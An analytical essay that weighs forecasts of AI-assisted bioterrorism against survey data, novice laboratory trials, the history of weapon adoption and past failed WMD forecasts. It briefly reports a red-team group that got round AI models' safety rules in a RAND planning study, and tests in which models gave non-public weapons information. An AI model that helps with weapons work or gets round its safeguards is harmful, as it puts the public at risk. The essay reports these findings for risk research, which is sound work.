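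The institute also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial were most accurate, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so they didn't agree much more closely than the whole group.

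Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers to questions about hypothetical future trials also became more alike, which the institute describes as a growing consensus. But the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about epidemics.

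### Why the later forecasts stayed near 0.3%

In the 2025 survey, the median expert forecast a 1.5% risk if AI met a condition that it had in fact met by April of that year. The follow-up began in or after August 2025, and its median forecast was 0.3%, which later fell to 0.2%. If the conditional forecast had been a good guide to what people would believe once the condition was met, the follow-up's median should have been much higher.

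The different wording can't explain this, because the follow-up's broader definition of an outbreak should have raised the forecasts slightly. Chance differences in who took part probably don't explain it either, because roughly three quarters of the forecasters in the follow-up gave 1% or less. The two groups may have differed systematically, but the larger share of superforecasters in the follow-up probably didn't matter much, because the generalists and the experts in the 2025 survey gave similar answers.

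The experts may also have imagined a different world. Someone who expected the test result in the 2030s, and had to suppose that it came by early 2026, might reasonably have pictured AI years ahead of schedule in everything, including practical help in the laboratory. The actual result was a high score on one test. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but AI also beat expectations on several other tests, so the world they imagined was not completely wrong.

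The trial gives forecasters a good reason to put less weight on test scores, and it may be why the median fell to 0.2%. But it can't explain the original 0.3%, which the forecasters gave before they saw the results. At the time, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. Although they expected a substantial effect in the laboratory, their 0.3% was the same as the 2025 survey's baseline.

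The way the institute asked the questions probably matters more. It also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was then 0.7%. Yet the median forecaster had already expected a slightly higher success rate with AI, 27%, in the original trial. The rise from 5% to 25% is a larger multiple than the expected rise from 12% to 27%, but the risk of an attack should depend more on how many people can do the work with AI than on the multiple. Forecasters may not think much about AI when asked directly about epidemics in 2028, whereas a conditional question draws their attention to it and may lead them to raise their estimate.

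Forecasters may also have anchored on the old rate, starting from a familiar number and moving too little. If they had seen the 2025 survey, 0.3% was an obvious place to start. It is also close to the base rate that teams in the 2022 tournament most often used for huge natural epidemics, a very different kind of event. The match could easily be a coincidence, and the answers varied too widely for most people to have simply copied a number. But 30 of the 65 forecasters didn't change their estimate after a result that surprised most of them, which is consistent with anchoring. Some may have had a good reason, such as thinking that novices contribute little to the risk.

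The conditional forecasts therefore probably exaggerate how much a test score should change the estimate, so a forecaster shouldn't adopt 1.5% just because AI has met the condition. She also shouldn't cite the later direct forecast of 0.3% as evidence that the historical rate still holds despite AI, because many of the people who gave that figure may not have thought hard about whether it does.

### What a larger effect in the laboratory would mean

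The two surveys' forecasts are much closer when conditioned on laboratory skill than on test scores. The next table shows the median annual risk under different assumptions about how many novices could do the work. In the 2025 survey, the work was making influenza virus, and in the follow-up, it was completing the trial's core tasks.

| Assumption | Survey | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of novices with AI succeed | Follow-up | 0.3% |
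| 25% succeed | Follow-up | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed | Follow-up | 1.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts | 2025 | 1.25% |

Different people gave nearly the same answer for a world in which half of novices have the skill. This suggests that the answer depends less on who took part, though it doesn't mean that the answer is right.

The follow-up's numbers also fit a simple pattern. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% comes from novices and grows in proportion to their success in the laboratory, while the other 0.2 points, from experts, states and accidents, stays fixed. If five times as many novices succeed, the risk is 0.5% plus 0.2%, or 0.7%. If ten times as many succeed, it is 1.2%, close to the median of 1.3%. The forecasters probably didn't reason this way, and combining medians is crude. Still, their answers imply that most of today's risk comes from people this sort of trial doesn't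 measure.

If the same pattern holds, the trial's combined estimate that AI multiplies success by 1.4 implies that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.34%. The top of the trial's range, 2.62, implies a risk of about 0.46%. The increase in risk from mid-2025 models helping novices with laboratory work would therefore be much smaller than the disagreement about the baseline risk, where the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

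The models have improved a great deal since then. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the trial as a snapshot for comparison with later ones, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These are cautious forecasts from people who had just overestimated AI's effect in a laboratory, and they could easily be too low, given how badly forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded, the forecasters' conditional answers would imply an annual risk of about 0.7%, more than three times their latest estimate.

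## Comparing other weapons that became easier to get

The survey respondents had to imagine what would happen if AI made biology easier. A forecaster can also look at what happened after other weapons became easier to get. Her reference class is lethal technologies that spread from governments or specialists to the public. For each one, she can ask whether violent groups adopted it, how long they took, and how much harm they did with it.

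Unlike the record of biological attacks, this class contains events to count. But none of these weapons is contagious, so they provide no evidence on whether a released virus would spread. They are more useful for judging how many people would attempt an attack, and how soon.

### Open and closed technologies

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, spent ten years collecting data for *Power to the People*, a book about how violent groups take up new technology. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020), she distinguishes closed periods of innovation from open ones. In a closed period, governments pay for the important weapons, keep the work secret and decide who has access. Governments developed nuclear weapons and radar this way. In an open period, companies sell new technology to anyone who wants it. Buyers don't need to understand how it works, and some find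 uses the inventor never intended. Cronin thinks the late 19th century was an open period and that another began in 1993, when the US government opened its information technology to commercial development.

Cronin also lists the features that attract violent groups to a technology. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) summarises these as being accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if the technology has many uses, works well alongside other new technologies, makes a good symbol and lends itself to surprises.

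The list is plausible, but Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) point out in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that nobody has tested it. Their version also replaces some of Hammes's later items with "mature", "commercially available" and "customizable". With ten or more loosely defined features to choose from, it is easy to explain after the fact why a weapon caught on. A proper test would look for technologies that had most of these features but that terrorists ignored.

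AI-assisted biology only partly fits the list. A chatbot is cheap, simple and available almost everywhere, but a dangerous virus is none of those things. Cronin counts gene-editing tools among today's open technologies, but she contrasts how such technologies spread with how biological weapons do. Unlike someone who bought dynamite, someone who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to make the weapon.

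### What happened with four technologies

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for civil engineering. Armies found it too unstable for long-range artillery, but mines and railways bought so much of it that governments were reluctant to restrict it, according to a review in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book. In Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. The Russian revolutionary group People's Will used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, which Hammes calls an early use. Anarchists around the world then took it up. Their bombings made news and drew recruits to anarchism, some of whom carried out more bombings. Cronin writes that the wave of bombings reached every continent except Antarctica and killed or injured thousands of civilians.

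Cronin found 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that access mattered a great deal, although factories were probably close to the cities and mines where political conflict was worst. Hammes adds that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while they continued in the United States, which failed to regulate. He counts 216 American bombings by anarchists and unionists from 1867 to 1934, or about three a year. But by 1908 the New York Times was reporting one a month in Chicago alone. Ordinary criminals may account for much of the difference, but counts of dynamite attacks depend on which attackers are included, as do counts of biological attacks.

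Small drones spread faster. Remote-controlled aircraft are an old hobby, but ordinary shops only began selling ready-to-fly camera drones in about 2010. In 2011 American authorities charged Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics student, with planning to bomb the Pentagon using a model aircraft. Hammes reports that separatists in Ukraine used small drones to attack four ammunition depots between 2015 and 2017, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in a single day and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Both campaigns took place in wars, where the groups had room to practise and soldiers to attack, and the separatists had Russian support, so these cases are weaker evidence about a few people working in secret in a peaceful country.

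Printed guns have been used much less. Plans for a mostly plastic pistol went online in 2013, and Cronin's book describes libertarians and right-wing extremists sharing such files on encrypted platforms. In October 2019, a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons that included some printed parts. He failed to get inside and his guns kept jamming, but he killed two people nearby. Rebels in Myanmar have since made printed guns in larger numbers, but terrorists elsewhere have mostly used ordinary firearms.

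Cyber weapons are different again. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to launch a cyber attack on the United States. Glazzard and colleagues write that no destructive cyber attack can yet be confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation. That claim is fairly narrow, since it leaves out lone individuals, minor hacks and attacks whose perpetrators were never identified. Even so, terrorists had 17 years to carry out such an attack, had said they wanted to, and had tools that criminals and hostile states were using all the time.

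| Technology | When the public could get it | Early attack | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | Killing of the tsar, 1881 | Worldwide within a few decades; 1,291 reported bombings | Thousands killed or injured |
| Small drones | About 2010 | Ukrainian ammunition depots, 2015 to 2017 | Routine for some armed groups by 2017 | Mostly to armies in these early campaigns |
| Printed guns | 2013 | Halle, 2019 | Limited, except among rebels in Myanmar | Two deaths at Halle |
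| Cyber weapons | 1990s | None confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation | None known | None known |

The delays are rough because the starting dates are debatable. The delay for drones is about five years, but it would be many decades if counted from the first model aircraft. For AI, a forecaster could count from the first popular chatbots in 2022 or from the models that matched expert virologists on a test in 2025. With either date, the absence of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is weak evidence that there won't be one, because none of the three technologies that attackers adopted led to a well-known attack within four years.

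### Why some weapons caught on

Price doesn't explain much of the difference. Printed guns and malicious software are cheap, but terrorists have made little use of either. A low price probably helps a weapon spread once people want it, as it did with dynamite, but doesn't make people want the weapon.

Reliability seems to matter more. Dynamite was the first high explosive that people could handle and detonate safely, and the Kalashnikov rifle became popular with insurgents because it was simple and rarely failed. A gun that jams can get its owner killed or arrested, so people who can get a factory-made gun have little reason to print one. Pathogens are unreliable weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's ten failures would not have encouraged even a group that admired its aims to copy its biological programme.

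These weapons also differ in how much skill the user still needs. By the time Islamic State took up drones, manufacturers had solved most of the difficult engineering. A cyber attack that causes physical destruction still takes considerable expertise, even though many of the basic tools are easy to find. Judging by how novices performed in the Active Site trial, AI-assisted biology currently looks more like the cyber case.

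A visibly successful attack can start a wave of similar ones. Would-be anarchists learned from newspapers that dynamite worked, and drone operators can post videos of their attacks. No terrorist has had a comparable success with a contagious disease, so would-be attackers do not yet have one to imitate.

Finally, a new weapon has to offer something that older ones don't. While governments worried about cyber attacks, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, which already did what they wanted. Printed guns appeal most where ordinary guns are scarce, which may be why they have been more successful in Myanmar than in the United States. Most terrorists can likewise do what they want without disease, but no older weapon would be enough for someone who wants to kill a large share of humanity. This is the one respect in which a pathogen could be more attractive than any technology in the table.

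The Kalashnikov also shows that access can change quickly without any new invention. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in 1948 and kept it secret for years. After it appeared in newspaper photographs of the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the Soviet leadership began to share it widely, and allied countries built their own factories. By Cronin's figures, soldiers, criminals and insurgents now kill a quarter of a million people a year with Kalashnikovs. An AI company could widen access much faster by releasing a capable model for anyone to download, although the people who downloaded it would get only advice, not a weapon.

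### The case that terrorists are conservative

Two articles published in 2026 argue that AI will change terrorism less than many people fear. Glazzard and colleagues base their argument on affordances, the things a tool allows its user to do, whether or not its designer intended them. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA discovered that a Swiss pocket timer, which reminded motorists when their parking would run out, was a cheap and reliable bomb component. Glazzard and colleagues think terrorists usually innovate this way, by finding new uses for ordinary objects, and rarely work at the frontiers of knowledge.

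A tool can also have a false affordance, meaning that it seems to make something possible but doesn't. For example, AI models gave novices wrong answers in the Active Site trial. Glazzard and colleagues expect that anyone trying to make a new biological weapon would still need a great deal of skill. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they find little evidence that it has made attacks more capable.

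They also worry about the harm done by exaggerating threats. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and money spent on unlikely threats can't be spent on likelier ones. This is a reasonable point about policy, but it is not evidence about how likely an attack is, because a government could overreact to a real risk.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian reach a similar view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026). They stress that if a new type of bomb doesn't go off, the terrorist group has wasted scarce money and time, embarrassed itself, and may have exposed itself to the police during testing. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, largely because they work. Byman and Subrahmanian call terrorists "capable adopters" rather than pioneers.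 Groups usually wait until a technology is on sale, in wide use, or proven by a government or industry, but they can then adopt it quickly and use it inventively. In 2023, for example, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

These articles are not fully independent, since Byman and Subrahmanian quote Glazzard and colleagues on how much of the debate is speculation. Cronin agrees with them that insurgents have historically avoided the most advanced technology and adapted what was already common. She differs mainly in thinking that terrorists will widen their range of weapons as more technologies become accessible, whereas the 2026 articles predict gradual improvements to what terrorists already do.

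Their shared principle, that terrorists adopt what is cheap, mature and reliable, implies that they will mostly ignore AI-assisted biology while it is difficult and uncertain, but that some would take it up if it became routine. The principle is therefore a good reason to expect few attempts in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to expect few in the 2030s, when the work may be easier.

Glazzard and colleagues ask analysts to rely on evidence of actual use rather than imagined catastrophes. This approach would have prevented many false alarms about cyber terrorism. But in the early 1870s, it would also have wrongly reassured analysts that terrorists would not use dynamite. Waiting for evidence works well when the first attack is small enough to learn from.

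Byman and Subrahmanian allow for this more explicitly. They worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake than about groups with supporters to protect, and they conclude that a small probability of catastrophe justifies sustained vigilance. Their claim about conservative groups may therefore be right for nearly all terrorists but not apply to the few who matter most to this forecast.

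### Technologies that nobody remembers

Dynamite and drones are in the reference class because violent groups used them. Hardly anyone writes about products that terrorists could have used but didn't, so a forecaster who collects famous cases will overestimate how often an accessible technology becomes a popular weapon. This selection bias also inflates estimates of harm, because people remember the most destructive cases.

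When a reviewer asked Cronin why she had concentrated on dynamite and the Kalashnikov, she replied that her book was not "a randomized examination of all lethal technologies". The book is about why those two weapons had an outsized effect. She also discusses some that did not, including the explosives guncotton, ballistite and gelignite, which failed to catch on as dynamite did. Choosing cases this way is sensible for learning how a weapon spreads, but it does not produce a base rate.

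The next table shows how the estimated adoption rate falls as the list grows. "Adopted" means that violent groups took up the technology widely. The last row adds 21 invented cases to represent products that nobody has thought to study.

| Technologies on the list | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamite, Kalashnikovs, small drones | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Also printed guns and cyber weapons | 3 of 5 | 60% |
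| Also guncotton, ballistite and gelignite | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Also gene-editing tools | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Also 21 forgotten technologies | 3 of 30 | 10% |

A forecast can change substantially depending on which technologies the forecaster remembers to include in the list. Suppose each share is the chance that somebody uses a newly accessible technology within 15 years, and that the risk is the same every year. The short list's 60% share then implies about a 6% chance of a first use each year, and the long list's 10% share implies about 0.7%. If the technology is AI-assisted biology, and a release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, as Righetti estimated, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1.2% with the short list and 0.14% with the long one. These are close to the high and low forecasts in earlier sections.

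Adding technologies to the list doesn't necessarily improve it. Guncotton and ballistite may have failed because dynamite was already available and did the same job, so they may not be separate failures. Gelignite is a doubtful example of failure because the IRA later used it in many bombs. Gene-editing tools are still too new for a forecaster to conclude that terrorists will never adopt them. To get a real base rate, a forecaster would have to list the technologies that became accessible in a given period before checking which of them terrorists used.

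The share in the third row also depends on how adoption is defined. Printed guns count as a failure in the table because few terrorists use them, but at least one attacker has. If a single use counts as adoption, printed guns and gelignite both move into the adopted column, and the share rises from 38% to at least 63%. Wide adoption is the better measure of danger for most weapons, but it may be the wrong one for a contagious disease.

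### Slow feedback and a single success

A drone operator can see on video that an attack missed and try again within the hour. Islamic State could learn from each of the 70 missions it flew in a day. Someone who releases a pathogen may wait days or weeks for any sign of illness, and if nobody falls ill, may not know which part of the plan failed. Groups are therefore likely to improve much more slowly with disease than they did with drones, and other groups are likely to be slower to copy them. A forecaster who assumed that biological attacks would spread as fast as drone attacks did would probably predict far too many of them.

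AI could speed up some of this learning. Byman and Subrahmanian note that it can suggest ideas and advise users on overcoming problems, which might save an attacker some failed attempts. They also caution that success in a simulation may not carry over to a real weapon. An attacker also can't learn from advice alone whether a release has worked.

Slow adoption is less reassuring for disease than for bombs and guns, because the harm from those weapons grows roughly with the number of attacks. The 1920 Wall Street bombing killed 30 people. If each of Cronin's 1,291 reported bombings had killed that many, the total would be about 39,000 deaths, well under half the toll of a single epidemic that killed 100,000.

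Suppose that AI led to one serious release of a contagious virus every 50 years on average, and that a fifth of these releases killed 100,000 people each. They would kill an average of 400 people a year, compared with about 16 a year for all the attacks in START's database. Yet the first 30 years would more likely than not pass without a release, and an analyst looking back on them would probably group AI-assisted biology with cyber weapons, as something terrorists talked about but never used.

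## Deciding how far AI breaks with the record

Statisticians call a change in the process that produces events a structural break. After such a break, the old frequency of events may no longer predict the new one. For example, 80 years without a flood is little reassurance about a town's future once engineers divert a river towards it. Two people can agree on every entry in the list of past biological attacks and still make very different forecasts if only one of them thinks AI is a structural break.

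### The argument that the record still holds

People who trust the record usually argue that few people want to cause mass death by disease, and that AI doesn't make anyone want to. They add that earlier advances that should have helped attackers, such as the internet and cheap DNA synthesis, brought no rise in attacks. They conclude that AI probably won't bring much of a rise either.

There is decent support for the claim that few people want to carry out biological attacks. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, terrorists other than Aum Shinrikyo and similar groups haven't shown much interest in biological weapons. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who go further and call it a "myth" that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks.

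In his essay, Thorstad criticizes Toby Ord, who estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of capable people could grow thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include one of the very rare people who want a worldwide catastrophe. Thorstad replies that Ord offers evidence of motive when he needs evidence of means, because the existence of a murderous cult doesn't show that biotechnology will soon let such a cult succeed. He also denies that Aum Shinrikyo, Ord's main example, was trying to destroy humanity.

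Thorstad's reply is stronger against Ord's estimate than against a forecast of 100,000 deaths. A pathogen that could end civilisation may be beyond anyone's ability to make, but Covid-19 killed more than 100,000 people within months. Still, Ord's multiplier looks far too large for AI in the near term. In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people who could make a virus and carry out the rest of the plan rises about elevenfold, to roughly a million. If one person in 100 million wanted to do so (an invented figure), a pool of a million would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person.

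AI probably doesn't create the wish to attack, but people choose weapons partly by what they can use. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the lack of attempts to start an epidemic is partly that doing so is technically difficult. If so, making success easier might draw in people who never appeared in any database, which is why his model doubles the rate of attempts among people without biology PhDs.

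The chemical record is the best answer to this objection, since it suggests that making a weapon easier to use does little to attract ordinary terrorists. But no crude chemical weapon can kill millions, so the record doesn't show whether someone who wanted to kill that many people would try if a weapon capable of it became easier to use.

The premise about earlier technology has the most data behind it. Ord notes that the cost of sequencing a genome (reading its genetic code) fell 10,000-fold in little more than a decade from 2007. Yet START's count of CBRN events has generally declined since 2000. If putting technical information online had helped would-be poisoners much, observers should have noticed more poisonings.

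For epidemics, though, the risk could have risen a lot without anyone seeing a rise in attacks. Suppose cheap DNA and the internet raised the expected number of successful epidemic attacks tenfold, from 0.01 per decade to 0.1. There would still be a 90% chance of a decade with none. One commenter on Thorstad's essay similarly argues that even if do-it-yourself biology were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, nobody could have empirical support for that now.

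Someone who believes in the danger could give this answer about any technology, however long the record stayed quiet, so it shouldn't settle the matter. It does mean that the quiet decades since 2000 are fairly good evidence about crude attacks but poor evidence about epidemics. AI also differs from the earlier advances. The internet supplied information and cheap synthesis supplied materials, but neither could suggest why an experiment had failed. Whether AI does this well enough to matter is an empirical question.

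### The argument for a break

Those who expect AI to break with the record draw on the same attacks. They argue that the observed rate is roughly intent multiplied by capability, and that capability has been the limiting factor. Because AI raises capability, they expect the rate to rise even if intent stays the same.

Multiplying the number of people who want to attack by the chance that each is capable works only if both figures describe the same people. Suppose 20 people in the world would seriously like to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.02. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 0.2. But if AI mostly helps students and professionals who have patience and money and know what to ask, average capability could rise tenfold while the 20 gain hardly anything. No trial can recruit people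 who want to attack, so forecasters have to assume that AI helps attackers about as much as it helps ordinary volunteers. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, because attackers may be more motivated than volunteers but also more isolated and less stable.

The word "limiting" is also not strictly accurate, because doubling either term in a product doubles the result. People who use it seem to mean that some of those who wanted to carry out an attack were unable to, and that capability has more room to grow. Aum Shinrikyo's ten failures are the clearest support for this. The Soviet Union's programme is sometimes cited too, but it is weaker evidence of difficulty than it first appears. By Ord's account it employed 9,000 scientists at its height, and an expert quoted by Thorstad judged that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. However, a weapon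 that fails to win battles could still start an epidemic.

The record of trained biologists is evidence against a break. Thousands of them have had the necessary skills for years, but investigators have blamed only one, Bruce Ivins, for a deadly attack, and he used an agent that doesn't spread from person to person. So people who already have the skills have almost always lacked the intent. Someone who expects a break can answer that trained biologists have careers to lose, and that people without that training, whose capability AI would change most, could be more willing to attack. This is plausible, but it's a guess that history can't confirm, because those people have never had the opportunity.

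That leaves the claim that AI raises capability, on which there is at least some research.

### Three studies from RAND

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published work on each part of the problem: the wish to attack, the planning, and the laboratory skill. The conclusions only seem to conflict because the researchers were asking different questions.

The pandemic prompted the work on terrorists' intent. In May 2020, CIR Magazine's *COVID-19 may reignite interest in biological weapons, terrorism risk experts warn* reported the fear that terrorists would take a new interest in such weapons after seeing a virus shut down much of the world. In RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022), John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna concluded that the chance of Islamic State or al-Qaeda pursuing biological weapons was "not zero" but that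 it was unlikely, given the difficulties involved and the easier alternatives. Gary Ackerman and two co-authors were less definite in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* (2022), which called the pandemic's implications for bioterrorism "complex and contingent".

This is useful evidence that the wish to use disease as a weapon is rare and hard to incite. But both of Parachini and Gunaratna's reasons are practical, and neither is that jihadists would refuse to use a disease on principle. If AI removed much of the difficulty, one of those reasons would weaken and the conclusion would need to be reconsidered. They also studied organisations that have followers and territory to consider, whereas many people's worries about AI concern individuals acting alone.

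*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested whether AI models helped people plan a biological attack. Teams of researchers played non-state attackers. Of the 12 main teams, four had only the internet and eight also had an AI model. Experts scored each team's plan for biological and operational feasibility, but nobody tried to carry the plans out. The two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, and the experts thought none of the plans was viable. RAND's summary says that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

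The experiment by Mouton and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. With eight teams against four, the average scores would have had to differ by about 1.4 times the typical spread between teams to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' backgrounds and skills probably mattered far more than access to AI. One additional team, whose members were skilled at getting round the models' safety rules, produced the highest-scoring plan. Judging by its chat logs, the plan seems to have scored well because the team read published research carefully, not because of the AI. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither this experiment's overall result nor a similar one from another experiment was conclusive, and that both were more useful as a guide to designing better studies.

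The models in the study date from 2023. The result was a fair reason in early 2024 to doubt that AI had already broken with the record, but it is a very poor one in October 2026, because AI has improved enormously since and Mouton and colleagues didn't measure how far short the 2023 models fell.

The third RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues against the idea that hands-on skill is a serious barrier. Brent and McKelvey draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and on past efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses. They use these to list the elements that make technical projects succeed, and argue that a language model can put all of them into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and report that the models gave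 accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

One success is weak evidence about how hard something is. The Norwegian is well known because he succeeded, and nobody has a list of the people who tried the same thing and gave up. Chemistry may also be easier to learn alone than biology, as the record of Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes suggests. And Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers, whereas the Active Site trial measured what beginners did with newer models and found no significant benefit. But the volunteers in that trial had eight weeks and no cause to devote themselves to. If the Norwegian case shows anything general, it shows how far an obsessed person can get, and a trial with undergraduates can't reproduce that obsession.

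If hands-on skill was never much of a barrier, and a determined amateur could always have worked from written instructions, it is harder to explain why nobody has done so. Either the instructions were too scattered for an amateur to use before AI, or very few people have wanted to try. Someone who accepts Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge should therefore become somewhat more confident that intent is rare, so those doubts change the forecast less than their paper's title implies.

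### A sceptic about the past who expects a different future

Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, reviews 25 years of fears about unconventional weapons in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, and is scathing about most of them. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, but terrorists went on to make only crude devices. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That is about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed, and their suspected sender was an expert.

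Bergen nevertheless concludes that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens as earlier militants could not. He makes the simplest argument for a structural break, that the barriers were high and are now coming down, and he doesn't say his earlier scepticism was wrong.

His evidence is mixed. He cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them a pathogen. He also cites tests of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 gave information about weapons of mass destruction that wasn't publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance. Both examples suggest that AI can do more than it could in 2023, but neither measures what an attacker could do with its help, and professional scientists made the Stanford viruses in a proper laboratory.

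Bergen also stresses that terrorists are often well educated. In a study he co-wrote in 2006, more than half of 79 jihadists involved in five major attacks had been to university, and engineering was their most popular subject. But this was true throughout the years in which they produced nothing worse than low-grade chemical weapons, so it can't show that there has been a break with the record. Their education could matter more if AI advice lets engineers do what they could not do alone, though that again depends on how good the advice is.

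Bergen seems most persuaded by who is raising the alarm. Politicians did so in the 2000s, and now the leaders of AI companies do. These leaders know their products better than Cheney knew al-Qaeda, but they also have their own reasons to describe those products as powerful, and they are not experts on terrorists. Their warning that AI outperforms virologists is about performance on technical questions, which has turned out to be a poor guide to what beginners can do.

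### Earlier forecasts of an attack

Bergen is far from the first to argue that the barriers are coming down. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the median respondent saw a 20% chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years. The average was 32.6%, and four people put it at 97% or more. One respondent explained, much as people now argue about AI, that "Biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons."

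Three years later, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by Congress, went further. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), opens with the forecast that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The Arms Control Association reports that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised the prediction.

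In 2016 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether anyone would carry out an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020. The community of 81 forecasters put the probability at 32%, according to Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016). The table shows this forecast with several others from the same period and the two earlier exercises.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Happened? |
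|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar (median) | Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 2015 | 20% | No |
| Lugar (median) | Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 2015 | 40% | No |
| Lugar (median) | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2015 | 20% | No |
| Commission | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Over 50%, without decisive action | Not on a large scale |
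| Metaculus | Attack with an engineered virus | 2020 | 32% | No |
| Metaculus | Terrorist group reportedly obtains a viable bioweapon sample | Resolved January 2019 | 29% | No |
| Metaculus | Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the US | 2020 | 15% | No |

A forecaster can use how often people who warned of an attack turned out to be right as a kind of second base rate, alongside how often attacks happen. So far the warnings in the table have all been wrong in the same direction, which looks damning.

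The forecasting record is less damning than it looks, because most of the forecasts gave the event less than an even chance. In Lugar's survey, the median five-year estimate for a biological attack was 10%, so a respondent who gave that estimate saw a 90% chance of no attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken to suggest, after four years in which nothing terrible had happened, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

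A better test is to compare how likely the failures would be if the forecasters were well calibrated with how likely they would be if the forecasters' probabilities were ten times too high. Lugar's 20% for a biological attack and Metaculus's 32% for an engineered virus are a reasonable pair to use because they cover separate periods. If both numbers were right, the chance that neither attack would happen was 0.8 × 0.68, or 54%. If the true probabilities were 2% and 3.2%, it was 95%. The failures are therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the forecasters exaggerated tenfold, which would raise someone's confidence that they did from 50% to about 64%.

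Adding the commission's forecast, read as 50%, raises the ratio to about 3.3 and the confidence to 77%. But its five years fall inside Lugar's ten, so this counts part of the same quiet period twice. The forecast also applied only if the world failed to act decisively, so if no attack came, anyone could say that the world had done so. The commission's members evidently didn't think so at first, since they repeated the conditional warning in a follow-up, *The Clock Is Ticking*, and again in a report card sent to President Obama in January 2010. The forecast also set no minimum number of deaths, so on a generous reading a single letter containing ricin would have fulfilled it.

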